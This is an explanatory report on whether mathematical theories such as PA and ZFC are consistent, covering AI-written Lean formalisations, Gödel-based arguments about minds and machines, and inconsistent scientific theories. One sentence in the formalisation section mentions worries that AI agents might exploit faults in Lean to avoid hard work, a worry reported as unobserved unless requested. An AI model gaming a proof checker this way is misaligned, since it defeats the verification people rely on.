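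People have since tried to rule out programming mistakes by proof. The programmer Joachim Breitner supervised Claude in writing a checker called con-leche, and Claude proved that everything the checker accepts has a model in set theory. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that the proof assumes that this set theory is consistent. The proof therefore protects against mistakes in con-leche's code, but it cannot protect against bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche or against inconsistent axioms. When Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

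### What the 2026 formalisations exposed

In August 2026 Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which Anthropic published in September. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that Andrew Wiles presented his proof of the theorem in June 1993, and that two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to close it, in the end with help from Richard Taylor. An attempt to formalise the theorem earlier than Anthropic's, led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, exposed an older mistake. Wheeler (2024), in a message to a mailing list, quotes a *New Scientist* report that Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a 60-year-old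 proof while translating it, and that the mathematicians quickly repaired it.

Most of the errors in Claude's run were its own. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, dozens of agents split the work into about 30,000 statements, and other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. These checks caught several false statements. One false statement passed a review, but another agent then worked out a case that the reviewer had only argued about and found a counterexample. On the last evening, an agent realised that it had approved a false lemma because it had assumed that a shift by a fixed amount respects addition, which it does not.

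The platform that coordinated the agents checked each statement separately, assuming that the statements it depended on were correct. This kind of check could miss circular reasoning, where A depends on B and B depends on A. The team therefore recompiled the entire proof elsewhere, compared every theorem with its intended statement, and confirmed that there were no circular dependencies.

The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test of the published literature. Groups describe symmetries, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them all, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's staff and dozens of AI agents turned it into 43.1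 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

Most of the problems they found were small, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. But 34 departures from the published argument were noteworthy, and one concerned a key step, the unbalanced group theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so the classification is true even though part of its proof was wrong for forty years.

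A formal proof can also prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In the Fermat project, a program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main library. Checking the statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A wrongly defined sporadic group would probably leave a gap in the list, which would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable if Lean's logic is sound.

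Such checking cannot directly detect inconsistent axioms, because a correct derivation from them passes every check. But the 1986 assertion provides some evidence of consistency. A published argument relied on the assertion before Axiom found counterexamples to it. If the axioms really implied both the assertion and its negation, mathematics would be inconsistent. Conflicts of this kind arise regularly, as with Voevodsky and Simpson, and when people look closely they find a mistake in one of the arguments. Such a conflict could instead reveal that the axioms are inconsistent, but so far none has.

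Failed attempts to prove false statements are evidence too. In an inconsistent theory, every false lemma has a proof. If Lean's logic had a short contradiction, AI agents with tens of thousands of statements to prove might well have stumbled on it. People worried that agents would exploit faults in Lean to avoid hard work, but Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to.

### What long use without a contradiction shows

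Contradictions have mostly appeared early. The five in the table took between one and nine years to find, and Frege's system lasted longest partly because few people read it. Zermelo's axioms date from 1908, and Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem proposed the axiom of replacement in 1922. Set theory has therefore gone more than ten times as long as any of these systems without a known contradiction, with far more users.

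This record has an obvious bias, because it contains only contradictions that people found. In 1971 the logician Rohit Parikh showed how misleading it could be. Add to PA a new word, "feasible", which the induction axioms may not use, and three axioms:

- 0 is feasible.
- If n is feasible, so is n+1.
- The number given by a tower of 10¹⁰⁰ twos, each the exponent of the one below, is not feasible.

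This theory is inconsistent, because we can start at 0 and add 1 until we reach the tower. There are much faster ways to derive the contradiction, but Parikh's result implies that any derivation must get longer as the tower gets higher, and this tower is so high that nobody could write one down. Anything the theory proves about ordinary arithmetic in a proof of manageable length already follows from PA. People could work in the theory for centuries without running into a contradiction.

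Long use therefore supports a weaker claim than consistency, that no proof of a contradiction is short enough for people to come across. This claim is close to the sentences Pudlák studied, which rule out contradictions up to a given length. To infer Con(ZFC) from it, we also need to assume that if a theory like ZFC is inconsistent, it has a fairly short proof of a contradiction.

This premise is plausible. The contradiction in Parikh's theory takes a very long proof to reach because one of the axioms mentions a gigantic number, and ZFC has no axiom of that sort. The five historical contradictions came from general principles that were too permissive, and such principles apply to small cases as well as large ones. But a theory with a long contradiction and no gigantic number in its axioms would not have made it into the table, so the record cannot establish the premise.

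The tests have also been uneven. Mathematicians write proofs that they already expect to work, and most of these use a small part of ZFC. Addition, multiplication and induction for simple properties come up constantly, but hardly anyone outside set theory needs the full axiom of replacement. The two formalisations total 56 million lines, but they provide little evidence about axioms that their proofs never use.

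Translations between theories partly make up for this. If any one of ZF, ZFC and ZF without regularity is inconsistent, all three are, so a search for a contradiction in one also tests the other two.

Studtmann asked which is the strongest theory in regular use that we know to be consistent, and was willing to accept degrees of confidence. Experience gives the strongest evidence for PA, whose axioms people rely on all the time, weaker evidence for ZFC, and still weaker evidence for the axioms about enormous infinite sets that specialists add to ZFC. Reinhardt's axiom was one of these.

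## Can people know that their own reasoning is consistent?

The consistency proofs and evidence discussed so far concern theories that somebody has written down. Nobody has written down everything people do when they reason, so it isn't obvious that Gödel's theorem applies to human reasoning. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that the theorem marks a difference between people and machines, because people can properly say that their own reasoning is consistent, while a consistent machine that does arithmetic can never prove its own consistency.

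### Lucas's argument

Lucas treats a machine that prints arithmetical theorems as a formal theory, because its built-in assumptions correspond to axioms and its operations to rules of inference. Ann is an imaginary mathematician who never tires or runs out of paper.

1. Suppose that some formal theory F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that Ann can establish.
2. Ann can do ordinary arithmetic, so F contains enough of it for the second theorem.
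3. Ann can see that her own reasoning is consistent, so she can see that F is consistent.
4. She can therefore establish Con(F).
5. Since F is consistent, it does not prove Con(F).
6. So Ann can establish something that F does not prove, which contradicts step 1.

F could be any formal theory, so no machine matches Ann. (Lucas used the sentence from Gödel's first theorem, which F proves equivalent to Con(F).)

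Lucas presents the argument as a game. An opponent who thinks minds are machines names a machine, and Lucas answers with a sentence it cannot produce. If the opponent adds that sentence, the result is a different machine, which cannot produce some other sentence. The same happens if the opponent builds in a rule that keeps adding such sentences. Turing remarked in 1950 that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas thinks beating one at a time is enough, because anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean one particular machine.

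The mathematician Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that no program can simulate some processes in the brain, and that physics will have to change to account for them.

### Why Ann may not know that F is consistent

Critics focus on step 3. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, traces this kind of argument to Ernest Nagel and James Newman in 1956. Hilary Putnam answered them in 1960. He pointed out that, given some theory F, Ann can prove only that if F is consistent, then F's Gödel sentence is true. F can prove this too, as the derivation from D1, D2 and D3 showed, so Ann has no advantage over F yet.

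Lucas would reply that Ann knows F to be consistent because F describes her own reasoning. But "my reasoning is consistent" and "F is consistent" are different claims, and she could know the first without the second if she didn't know that F describes her. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, makes this precise. He shows that the following three claims cannot all be true:

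- Ann can prove that F contains enough arithmetic.
- Ann can prove that everything F proves follows from what she can prove.
- F proves everything that follows from what Ann can prove.

Lucas rejects the third claim, but Gödel's theorem does not determine which claim to reject. Ann might be a machine whose program is so complicated that she cannot verify the second claim. To write down Con(F), she also needs to know F's axioms. If someone gave her F as a sealed box that prints theorems, she could watch the output forever without learning which sentence Con(F) is.

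Benacerraf's result is that if F matches Ann, she cannot prove both of the first two claims about it, even if she doesn't know that it matches her. In his reply, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) accepted Benacerraf's point that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

Penrose thought it implausible that mathematicians follow rules whose soundness they cannot recognise. Putnam (1995), in a review of *Shadows of the mind*, replies that Penrose considered programs simple enough to understand completely and programs too long to write down, but left out programs that people could write down and not understand. A program that simulates an idealised mathematician might fill a volume the size of the New York telephone book, and nobody could tell from reading it that the program prints only truths.

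Putnam's reply to this version of the argument is convincing. Artemov argues in *Provability of Consistency* that selector proofs also undermine the argument, because they let a machine verify its own consistency, but his claim depends on his disputed account of what consistency is.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had already avoided Lucas's mistake in a lecture of 1951. He distinguished the arithmetical sentences that are true from those that people can in principle prove, by any method whatever. Koellner calls the latter "absolutely provable" and identifies them with what an idealised human mind could produce. Gödel's conclusion is a disjunction: either no machine can match this idealised mind, or there are arithmetical problems that it can never solve. Both could be true. The argument is short:

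1. Suppose that a formal theory F proves exactly the absolutely provable sentences of arithmetic.
2. Everything absolutely provable is true, so F is sound and therefore consistent.
3. Con(F) is true, and F does not prove it. F does not prove its negation either, because the negation is false.
4. So the idealised mind can neither prove nor refute Con(F).

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that no machine matches the mind and that people can in principle solve every mathematical problem, but he did not think that he could prove either. He thought that if no machine matches the mind, the mind cannot be reduced to the brain, which seems to be a finite machine. He also thought that if there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, mathematics cannot be merely our creation, because creators know everything about what they create.

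The second consequence doesn't follow. People invented the rules of the busy beaver game, but they don't know the value of BB(6).

Koellner tests these arguments by stating the assumptions as axioms. He combines PA with principles about absolute provability: all truths of logic are absolutely provable, modus ponens preserves absolute provability, whatever is absolutely provable is true, and if something is absolutely provable, it is absolutely provable that it is. He adds the usual axioms about truth. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this system. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson settled how the system bears on three claims about the mind:

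| Claim | Is it compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine matches the idealised mind | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind knows that some machine matches it | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which the idealised mind knows that it matches | No (Reinhardt) |

An idealised mathematician could therefore be a machine, and could even know that she is one, as long as she didn't know which machine she was. No argument from these axioms alone can establish Lucas's conclusion. A defender of Lucas could add the assumption that she can tell of every formal theory whether it is consistent. But anyone who could do that could also settle every universal sentence, as the section on the halting problem showed. Koellner's example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2018. No program can settle every universal sentence, so the added assumption already contains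 Lucas's conclusion.

Feferman doubted that these are the only alternatives. In 2009 he suggested that mathematicians reason from a finite number of open-ended principles, such as induction for any property they may come to understand. The consequences of these principles depend on concepts that people acquire later, so no formal theory with a fixed vocabulary captures the principles. On this view, mathematicians are not confined to one formal theory, but they also have no special power to recognise consistency.

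### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that avoids Benacerraf's objection, because Ann doesn't need to discover that F describes her. She only supposes it:

1. Suppose that F describes Ann's reasoning. Let F⁺ be F with this supposition as an extra premise.
2. Ann holds that whatever she can establish is true. On the supposition, then, everything F proves is true, and so is everything F⁺ proves.
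3. F⁺ is therefore consistent.
4. Ann has just derived Con(F⁺) from the supposition. F can do whatever she can, so F⁺ proves Con(F⁺).
5. By the second theorem F⁺ is inconsistent, which contradicts step 3. So F does not describe Ann's reasoning.

The difficulty is in step 2, which requires Ann to be able to establish that whatever she can establish, on any subject, is true. This leads to a contradiction without any mention of machines. Let N be the sentence "Ann cannot establish N". Ann can reason that if she could establish N, it would be true, and so she could not establish it. She concludes that she cannot establish N. But that conclusion is N, so she has now established it.

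Anyone, human or machine, who claims to have established the unrestricted principle therefore contradicts themselves. They can avoid the contradiction by limiting the principle to arithmetical sentences, as Koellner's axioms allow, but Penrose's argument needs a stronger principle than that.

Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that resolving paradoxes of this kind would give a clear proof that minds are not machines. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, reconstructs Penrose's argument in a system called DTK, in which "true" and "provable" can apply to sentences that contain those words. Gödel's disjunction is also provable in DTK, but Koellner finds two illegitimate steps in Penrose's argument. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps but still judges the argument partly inconclusive. Corradini and Galvan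 (2024) likewise trace the argument's greatest difficulties to the unrestricted use of "true".

### People who make mistakes

Ann is imaginary, and real mathematicians contradict themselves. Lucas considered whether people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem would not apply. He replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". An inconsistent theory proves everything, he argued, whereas people are selective about what they say and withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction.

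People don't believe everything, but this is also a reason to think that their beliefs don't form a theory. If someone's beliefs included everything that follows from them, a single contradiction would commit her to 0=1. People hold two contradictory beliefs for years without concluding that 0=1, because they never put the two together.

Contradictory beliefs can be reasonable. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described the preface paradox, in which an author has checked and believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that it surely contains errors. Her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, the preface is false. If the book makes 1,000 independent claims and she is 99.9 per cent sure of each, the probability that they are all true is about 37 per cent, so she should believe each claim and also believe that at least one is probably false.

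Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such a person, because her beliefs don't satisfy the conditions its proof requires. Suppose she believes whatever she is at least 99 per cent sure of. If she is 99 per cent sure of A, and 99 per cent sure that if A then B, she may be only 98 per cent sure of B. Her beliefs therefore don't satisfy any counterpart of D2, the condition on joining proofs. Her reason for doubting that her beliefs are consistent is simply that she has made mistakes before.

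The paradox does not carry over to theories such as PA. PA has infinitely many theorems, but they are all true if the axioms are, so the risk of falsehood doesn't grow with each new one. Each of the author's claims needs separate support and adds its own risk. It therefore makes sense to be far more confident that PA is consistent than that one's own opinions about mathematics are.

Penrose replied to the objection that mathematicians make mistakes by saying that they correct their errors on reflection. Putnam answered that we would then have to compare them with programs that can also revise their answers, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to those. For example, a program can start by answering that no program halts. It then runs every program, a few steps of each at a time, and changes its answer for any that halts. Its final answer about each program is correct, but it doesn't solve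 the halting problem, because there is no general way to tell whether its current answer is final.

Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems*, proves a version of the second theorem for reasoners that can withdraw their claims. It covers only a reasoner's settled claims, the ones it makes and never withdraws. The theorem assumes something slightly stronger than the consistency of these claims. For any given check, they must not include both "some number passes this check" and, for each number, the claim that it fails. If a program's settled claims meet this condition and include Peano arithmetic, they don't include the statement that they meet it.

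Savelyev applies the result to humanity as a whole, counting a claim as asserted when most people accept it. He concludes that either the human brain does something no program can do, or there is a true arithmetical sentence that humanity will never settle. He finds it inconceivable that humanity's settled claims lack the property he assumes, because human knowledge seems to converge on the truth. This assumption is optimistic about majority opinion, and nobody could check it because we never know which of our current claims are settled.

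Lucas also asserted his own consistency because he thought that people can in a sense decide to be consistent, by resolving to withdraw one side of any contradiction they find. Feferman's altered list of PA's axioms shows that this resolution guarantees little. Someone could accept all of PA's axioms in order and drop an axiom as soon as she finds a contradiction between it and the earlier ones. The axioms that she never drops are exactly those on Feferman's list, and PA proves that they are consistent. But she can't tell from this whether she will have to drop any of the axioms that she accepts today.

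Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that every attempt to apply Gödel's or Turing's theorem to people or machines has assumed that they never err. He proves a theorem without this assumption. Roughly, if a person or machine can prove certain facts about which halting problems a piece of software answers correctly, that person or machine can also prove that it settles some halting problem that the software does not. So nobody, fallible or not, can prove such facts about software that matches their own abilities.

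The comparison between people and machines changes once we allow for error. Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Aaronson argues that mathematicians are no more certain of unproven consistency statements than machines would be. He was about 98 per cent confident that P differs from NP, an open conjecture about computing. A program can also assign a high probability to a sentence that it can't prove.

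### Does accepting a theory commit us to its consistency?

Most people who ask whether their reasoning is consistent have in mind a particular theory they accept, such as PA, and want to know whether accepting it gives them reason to accept Con(PA). On the usual view it does, because PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs all its theorems are true. This argument cannot be carried out in PA, which has no definition of truth for all its sentences. But we can add the word "true" to PA's vocabulary, with axioms for how the truth of a compound sentence depends on the truth of its parts. The enlarged theory proves Con(PA) if its induction axioms may use the new word; otherwise it proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not already prove. So the step from PA to Con(PA) depends on our willingness to reason by induction about truth, and people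 who understand induction in Feferman's open-ended way will do this without hesitation.

The implicit commitment thesis in philosophy is the claim that anyone who accepts a theory T is thereby committed to statements that T does not prove, such as Con(T), the statement that T is consistent.

The thesis can be applied repeatedly. If accepting PA commits us to PA plus Con(PA), then accepting this stronger theory commits us to its consistency too, and so on. This gives the sequence of theories T₀ (PA itself), T₁, T₂, …, which Vardi asked Artemov about. We can combine all of these into a theory T_ω and then add Con(T_ω). In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing asked how much of arithmetic we could prove by continuing in this way through the infinite ordinals.

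The answer seems at first to be astonishing. Turing showed that every true universal sentence has a proof just one step after T_ω. But it depends on how we describe T_ω. A formal theory with infinitely many parts needs a program that lists them, and different programs can list the same parts. Take Goldbach's conjecture, and let a program do the following:

- It lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and checks another even number before each new entry.
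- If it ever finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, it adds one more entry, the theory "U plus Con(U)". Here U is the theory that combines everything on the program's own list.

The theory U plus Con(U) proves Goldbach's conjecture. If some even number failed the check, U would contain Con(U) as an axiom. U would then prove its own consistency, so by the second theorem it would be inconsistent. This contradicts Con(U), so no even number fails.

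If the conjecture is true, the program lists only T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, so U is T_ω and the proof is sound. If it is false, U is inconsistent and the proof is worthless. So we can't trust the proof unless we already know the conjecture is true. Turing saw that using these theories still requires judgement, but only about whether a given program really describes a stage in the sequence.

In 1962 Feferman extended the result by adding a stronger reflection principle instead of consistency sentences: if T proves of each number that it has a certain property, then every number has it. Every true sentence of arithmetic then has a proof at some stage. With consistency sentences alone, some truths of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" have no proof at any stage. The difficulty of recognising stages remains in both cases.

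In Lucas's game, Ann can go beyond any given theory by adding its consistency sentence, but a program can add such sentences too. To stay ahead of every program, she would have to recognise every correct description of an infinite stage of this process. No program can do this, and there is no evidence that people can.

### Dean's objection

The philosopher Walter Dean rejected the implicit commitment thesis in 2015. He argued that some people have principled reasons for accepting a theory and nothing beyond it. One example is a finitist who agrees with Tait that PRA captures exactly finitary reasoning. Adding Feferman's reflection principle for PRA to PRA gives all of PA. So if accepting PRA committed people to this principle, Tait's finitist would have to accept PA, and her position would be incoherent. Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the arithmetical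 truths that we can recognise from our understanding of the natural numbers alone. Someone with this view accepts PA but thinks Con(PA) depends on further ideas.

In a 2019 reply, Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza argued that everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a minimum, which includes the claim that its axioms are true, but that whether they are also committed to reflection principles depends on why they accept the theory. This seems right, and it explains why the thesis is so plausible in ordinary cases. Most people accept PA because they think its axioms are true of the natural numbers, and they are willing to use induction when they reason about proofs. They are therefore committed to Con(PA), unlike Dean's finitist.

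But someone can depend on a theory's consistency without being committed to asserting it. Suppose Tait's finitist uses PRA to prove that some program never halts, and therefore stops watching it. If PRA were inconsistent, it would prove this about every program, including those that halt. So she relies on PRA's consistency, although she has no finitary proof of it.

### Trust without proof

Some philosophers conclude that people may be justified in trusting basic principles for which they have no proof or evidence. Crispin Wright developed such a view in 2004. He calls something a presupposition of an inquiry if doubting it would mean doubting that the inquiry is worthwhile or competent. In his view, we are entitled to trust a presupposition if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rely on other presuppositions that are no more secure.

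The consistency of our basic arithmetic seems to meet both conditions. Doubting it would mean doubting every calculation that relies on it, nobody has found a contradiction, and the known consistency proofs assume principles that are hardly more secure than arithmetic itself. This also answers the regress argument, since we may rely on a theory before anyone has proved it consistent. Leon Horsten applied a similar idea to reflection in 2021. He argued that people who reflect on a theory they already accept can gain a warranted belief in its consistency, even though the reflection doesn't justify the belief by proving it from something more basic.

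In 1961, Lucas had made the stronger claim that we must assume our own consistency "if thought is to be possible at all". The preface paradox shows that this is wrong about a person's beliefs as a whole, since the careful author can think clearly while believing that some of her beliefs are false. It isn't true of set theory either, because people would go on counting and reasoning if ZFC turned out to be inconsistent.

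Wright's notion of entitlement is more modest, but it does not guarantee that what we trust is true, and it won't persuade someone who prefers to suspend judgement. The case for being entitled to trust ZFC is also weaker than the case for arithmetic, because people can do most of mathematics without presupposing that ZFC is consistent. Frege was arguably entitled to trust Law V until June 1902, when Russell's letter gave him a reason to think it false.

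## What would be lost if a theory in use turned out to be inconsistent?

Frege's system contained a contradiction for nine years before Russell found it, but this did no harm outside logic because nobody had built anything with the system. In 1939 Alan Turing attended the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, and the two argued about what could have happened if somebody had used it to build something.

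### The falling bridge

Wittgenstein thought people were too afraid of contradictions. If a man says "I am lying", it seems to follow that he isn't lying, and from this that he is. Wittgenstein's comment was "Well, so what?" In his view, nobody does anything with the sentence, and we can decide to draw no conclusions from it.

Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, distinguishes two objections that Turing made. The first was that dropping the rule "everything follows from a contradiction" doesn't help, because other rules have the same effect. The derivation near the start of this report, for example, needs only two ordinary rules about "or". The second was practical. Suppose clerks use a logical system to do the calculations for a bridge, the bridge falls down, and someone then finds a contradiction in the system. According to *The Bridge (Lecture XXII)* (2020), an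 online transcript, Turing held that you can't be confident in applying a calculus "until you know that there is no hidden contradiction in it".

Wittgenstein answered that a bridge falls either because the engineers used a wrong natural law or because somebody miscalculated. In 1977 the philosopher Charles Chihara, siding with Turing, pointed out a third possibility, that the engineers have the right data and follow every rule, but the rules themselves are bad. Rechecking the data and the calculations would then reveal no error.

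Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein, arguing that if the engineers have adopted suitable rules against reasoning from contradictions, breaking those rules is a miscalculation like any other, and a careful check will find it. If their system proves both that force equals mass times acceleration and that it doesn't, the danger comes from the second statement being false. A consistent system with a false law of motion would be just as dangerous. *Not a difference of opinion* (2024) goes further and argues that Wittgenstein was examining what Turing meant by saying that such bridges would fall, not denying that they would.

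Matthíasson is right that only falsehoods bring down bridges. But in his defence, the engineers use a system whose rules already limit the damage from a contradiction, while Turing's clerks use one like Frege's, which has no such rules. A clerk could derive a false sum in that system without breaking any rule, so checking the steps would not reveal the fault. Knowing that the system is consistent would rule this out.

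### What consistency guarantees

Turing claimed that someone multiplying in Frege's symbolism could use Russell's paradox to get a wrong answer. A consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic can't prove a wrong product. If such a theory proved that 12 × 12 is 145, it would also prove by calculation that 12 × 12 is 144 and that 144 is not 145, which is a contradiction. So if people get a wrong product without breaking a rule, they have shown that their theory is inconsistent.

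As the first section explained, consistency also rules out false universal theorems, but not false existential ones. The table applies this to claims about a program that controls a drawbridge and takes no input, assuming in each case that a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves the claim.

| Claim about the program | Kind of sentence | Could the claim still be false? |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers the bridge within 10,000 steps | Finite calculation | No |
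| It never raises the bridge while the barrier is open | Universal | No |
| It eventually lowers the bridge | Existential | Yes |
| Each time it raises the bridge, it later lowers it | "For every x there is a y" | Yes |

The third claim could be false, because if a program leaves the bridge up forever, no step in its run refutes the claim. PA*, for example, has a false axiom of this kind, that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) will eventually succeed.

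If a theory proves that a program will halt within 10,000 steps, anyone can check this by running the program for that long. People who trust only that a theory is consistent can therefore rely on its proofs that something will never happen, or will happen by a stated time. To rely on a proof that something will happen eventually, they must also trust that the theory proves no false existential sentence.

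An inconsistent theory guarantees none of this, since it proves all four claims and their negations.

### What would survive a contradiction in ZFC

If someone derived 0=1 from the axioms of ZFC and several independent programs confirmed the derivation, a ZFC proof of a statement would no longer be a reason to believe it. Theorems already proved in ZFC would not become false, and many have support that does not depend on set theory. For example, anyone could still run the winning five-state busy beaver machine and count its steps.

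The damage would depend on which axioms the contradiction used. If a theory T proves that S is consistent, but S is inconsistent, then T has proved a false universal sentence, so T is inconsistent too. This means that an inconsistency in one theory carries over to theories of higher consistency strength, but not necessarily to those of lower strength.

| Weakest theory with a contradiction | Other theories that would fall | Theories that might survive |
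|---|---|---|
| ZF | ZFC, Lean's logic | Type theory with an axiom of infinity, New Foundations, PA |
| Type theory with an axiom of infinity | New Foundations and everything in the row above that falls | PA |
| PA | Heyting arithmetic and everything in the rows above that falls | Primitive recursive arithmetic |

In the first case, a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish nothing until somebody carried it over to a weaker system. This would be tedious but probably possible, because ordinary mathematics rarely needs the full strength of ZF. Even in the second case, science might lose very little. Solomon Feferman designed a system called W to show how much mathematics can be done on the basis of PA.

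W is named after Hermann Weyl, who in 1918 tried to rebuild the theory of real numbers without assuming a completed totality of all sets of numbers. Weyl took the natural numbers as given and accepted only sets of them that a formula can define by referring to numbers, not to all sets of numbers. Real numbers correspond to definable sets of fractions. In ordinary mathematics, every bounded *set* of real numbers has a smallest upper bound, but Weyl's approach yields this only for bounded *sequences*, whose members come in a list. Sequences are enough for most of calculus.

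The main technical result is that W is a conservative extension of PA, which means that PA already proves every arithmetical sentence that W proves. If W were inconsistent, it would prove the arithmetical sentence 0=1, so PA would prove it too and would also be inconsistent. Doing calculus in W therefore carries no greater risk of contradiction than doing arithmetic in PA, although W also deals with real numbers and functions.

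In *Scientifically applicable mathematics in weak systems* (1997), Feferman conjectures that W can formalise all or almost all of the mathematics that scientists apply. In a message quoted in *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics* (Davis 1998), he says that W "apparently" covers all such mathematics accepted so far. No proof could settle the conjecture, because it is a claim about what scientists use. People can only support it by formalising one branch of mathematics after another in W, and a future physical theory could be an exception.

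Feferman used the result against an argument, associated with W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, that the success of science gives us reason to believe in the mathematical objects it cannot do without. He discusses the argument in *Why a Little Bit Goes a Long Way* (Feferman 2023), a paper from the 1990s that is now online. If W is enough for science, the success of science supports little more than arithmetic, and a contradiction in the stronger axioms would not cast doubt on the science.

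Pure mathematics would lose more. W can't prove Con(PA), because PA would then prove its own consistency. It also can't prove Robertson and Seymour's graph minor theorem, which needs much stronger principles. If type theory with an axiom of infinity were inconsistent, mathematicians would have to find another system that was strong enough to prove such theorems and worth trusting.

### Calculus before limits

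Science has also used premises that look contradictory, and the early calculus is the best-known example. To find how steep the curve y = x² is at a point, Isaac Newton compared x with x+o, where o is a tiny increase:

1. The height of the curve grows by (x+o)² − x², which is 2xo + o².
2. Dividing by o gives 2x + o. This step requires that o is not zero.
3. Dropping the remaining o gives the steepness, 2x. This step treats o as zero.

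Bishop George Berkeley attacked this reasoning in 1734. Using both assumptions freely would indeed lead to a contradiction. If o is zero, then o × 1 = o × 2, and if we may also divide by o, then 1 = 2.

Nobody did this, because the method specified when to make each assumption. The philosopher of science Peter Vickers, whose book *Understanding Inconsistent Science* examines eight alleged cases, separates the method from its justification. The method, as a list of instructions, could be called inconsistent only if it gave wrong answers or different answers to the same question, and it did neither. In a review of the book, Bangu (2014) finds Vickers's account of the justification convincing too. Newton had an argument close to the modern one, in which o never becomes zero and 2x + o comes as near to 2x as we like. Leibniz regarded infinitely small quantities as useful fictions. Johann Bernoulli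 is more likely to have held contradictory beliefs, but he was busy solving problems and hardly thought about the foundations.

### Bohr's atom and Kirchhoff's screen

In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom move around the nucleus only in certain orbits and give off no light while they stay in them. Classical electrodynamics, the theory of electric charges and fields, implies that an orbiting electron constantly radiates energy and so spirals into the nucleus. Bohr's model nevertheless gave the right value for the constant that determines the frequencies of hydrogen's light and predicted the spectrum of ionised helium, as the 2011 blog post *Vickers (2011)* recounts.

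Physicists used both Bohr's theory of the atom and classical electrodynamics, which contradict each other if accepted without restriction. They calculated the frequency of light from Bohr's orbits and then described the light by the classical theory. Vickers, in *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, notes that they saw the conflict at once. Those who took Bohr's assumptions seriously regarded the classical theory as an approximation to something not yet discovered. Muller (2014), in *The slaying of the iMongers*, adds that a theory that succeeds where an accepted one fails must contradict it somewhere, so the conflict with classical electrodynamics is not a contradiction within Bohr's theory.

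The later theory that grew out of Bohr's contained a real contradiction. One of its rules prohibited certain orbits because they would take the electron through the nucleus. Another principle said that a slow, smooth change in an atom's surroundings turns one permitted state into another. In 1926 Wolfgang Pauli showed that the two conflict. Muller thinks physicists could easily have restricted the second principle, but they didn't have to, because quantum mechanics replaced the theory that same year. Bangu counts only two clear inconsistencies in Vickers's book, this one and one in Newtonian cosmology.

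Gustav Kirchhoff's formula of 1882 shows more clearly how people can use contradictory assumptions successfully. It gives the brightness of light that has passed through a hole in a screen. To derive it, Kirchhoff assumed that the light in the hole behaves as if there were no screen, and that there is no light right behind the solid part. The formula predicts the results of experiments very well. But in 1892 Henri Poincaré noticed that it gives values in the hole and right behind the screen that contradict the two assumptions. Physicists therefore don't use it that close to the screen. They already knew that the assumptions were not exactly true, since no real screen has zero thickness, so they had no reason to believe everything that followed from them.

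### Is classical electrodynamics inconsistent?

Frisch (2004), in *Inconsistency in Classical Electrodynamics*, argued that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent, which is more surprising because textbooks still teach the theory and engineers use it daily. His main example is a synchrotron, a ring in which magnets keep fast electrons moving in a circle.

1. According to the force law that physicists normally use, a constant magnetic field bends the electron's path into a circle and does not change its speed. Its energy therefore stays the same.
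2. The electron's direction keeps changing, so it is accelerating. By Maxwell's equations, which describe how charges produce fields, an accelerating charge radiates energy.
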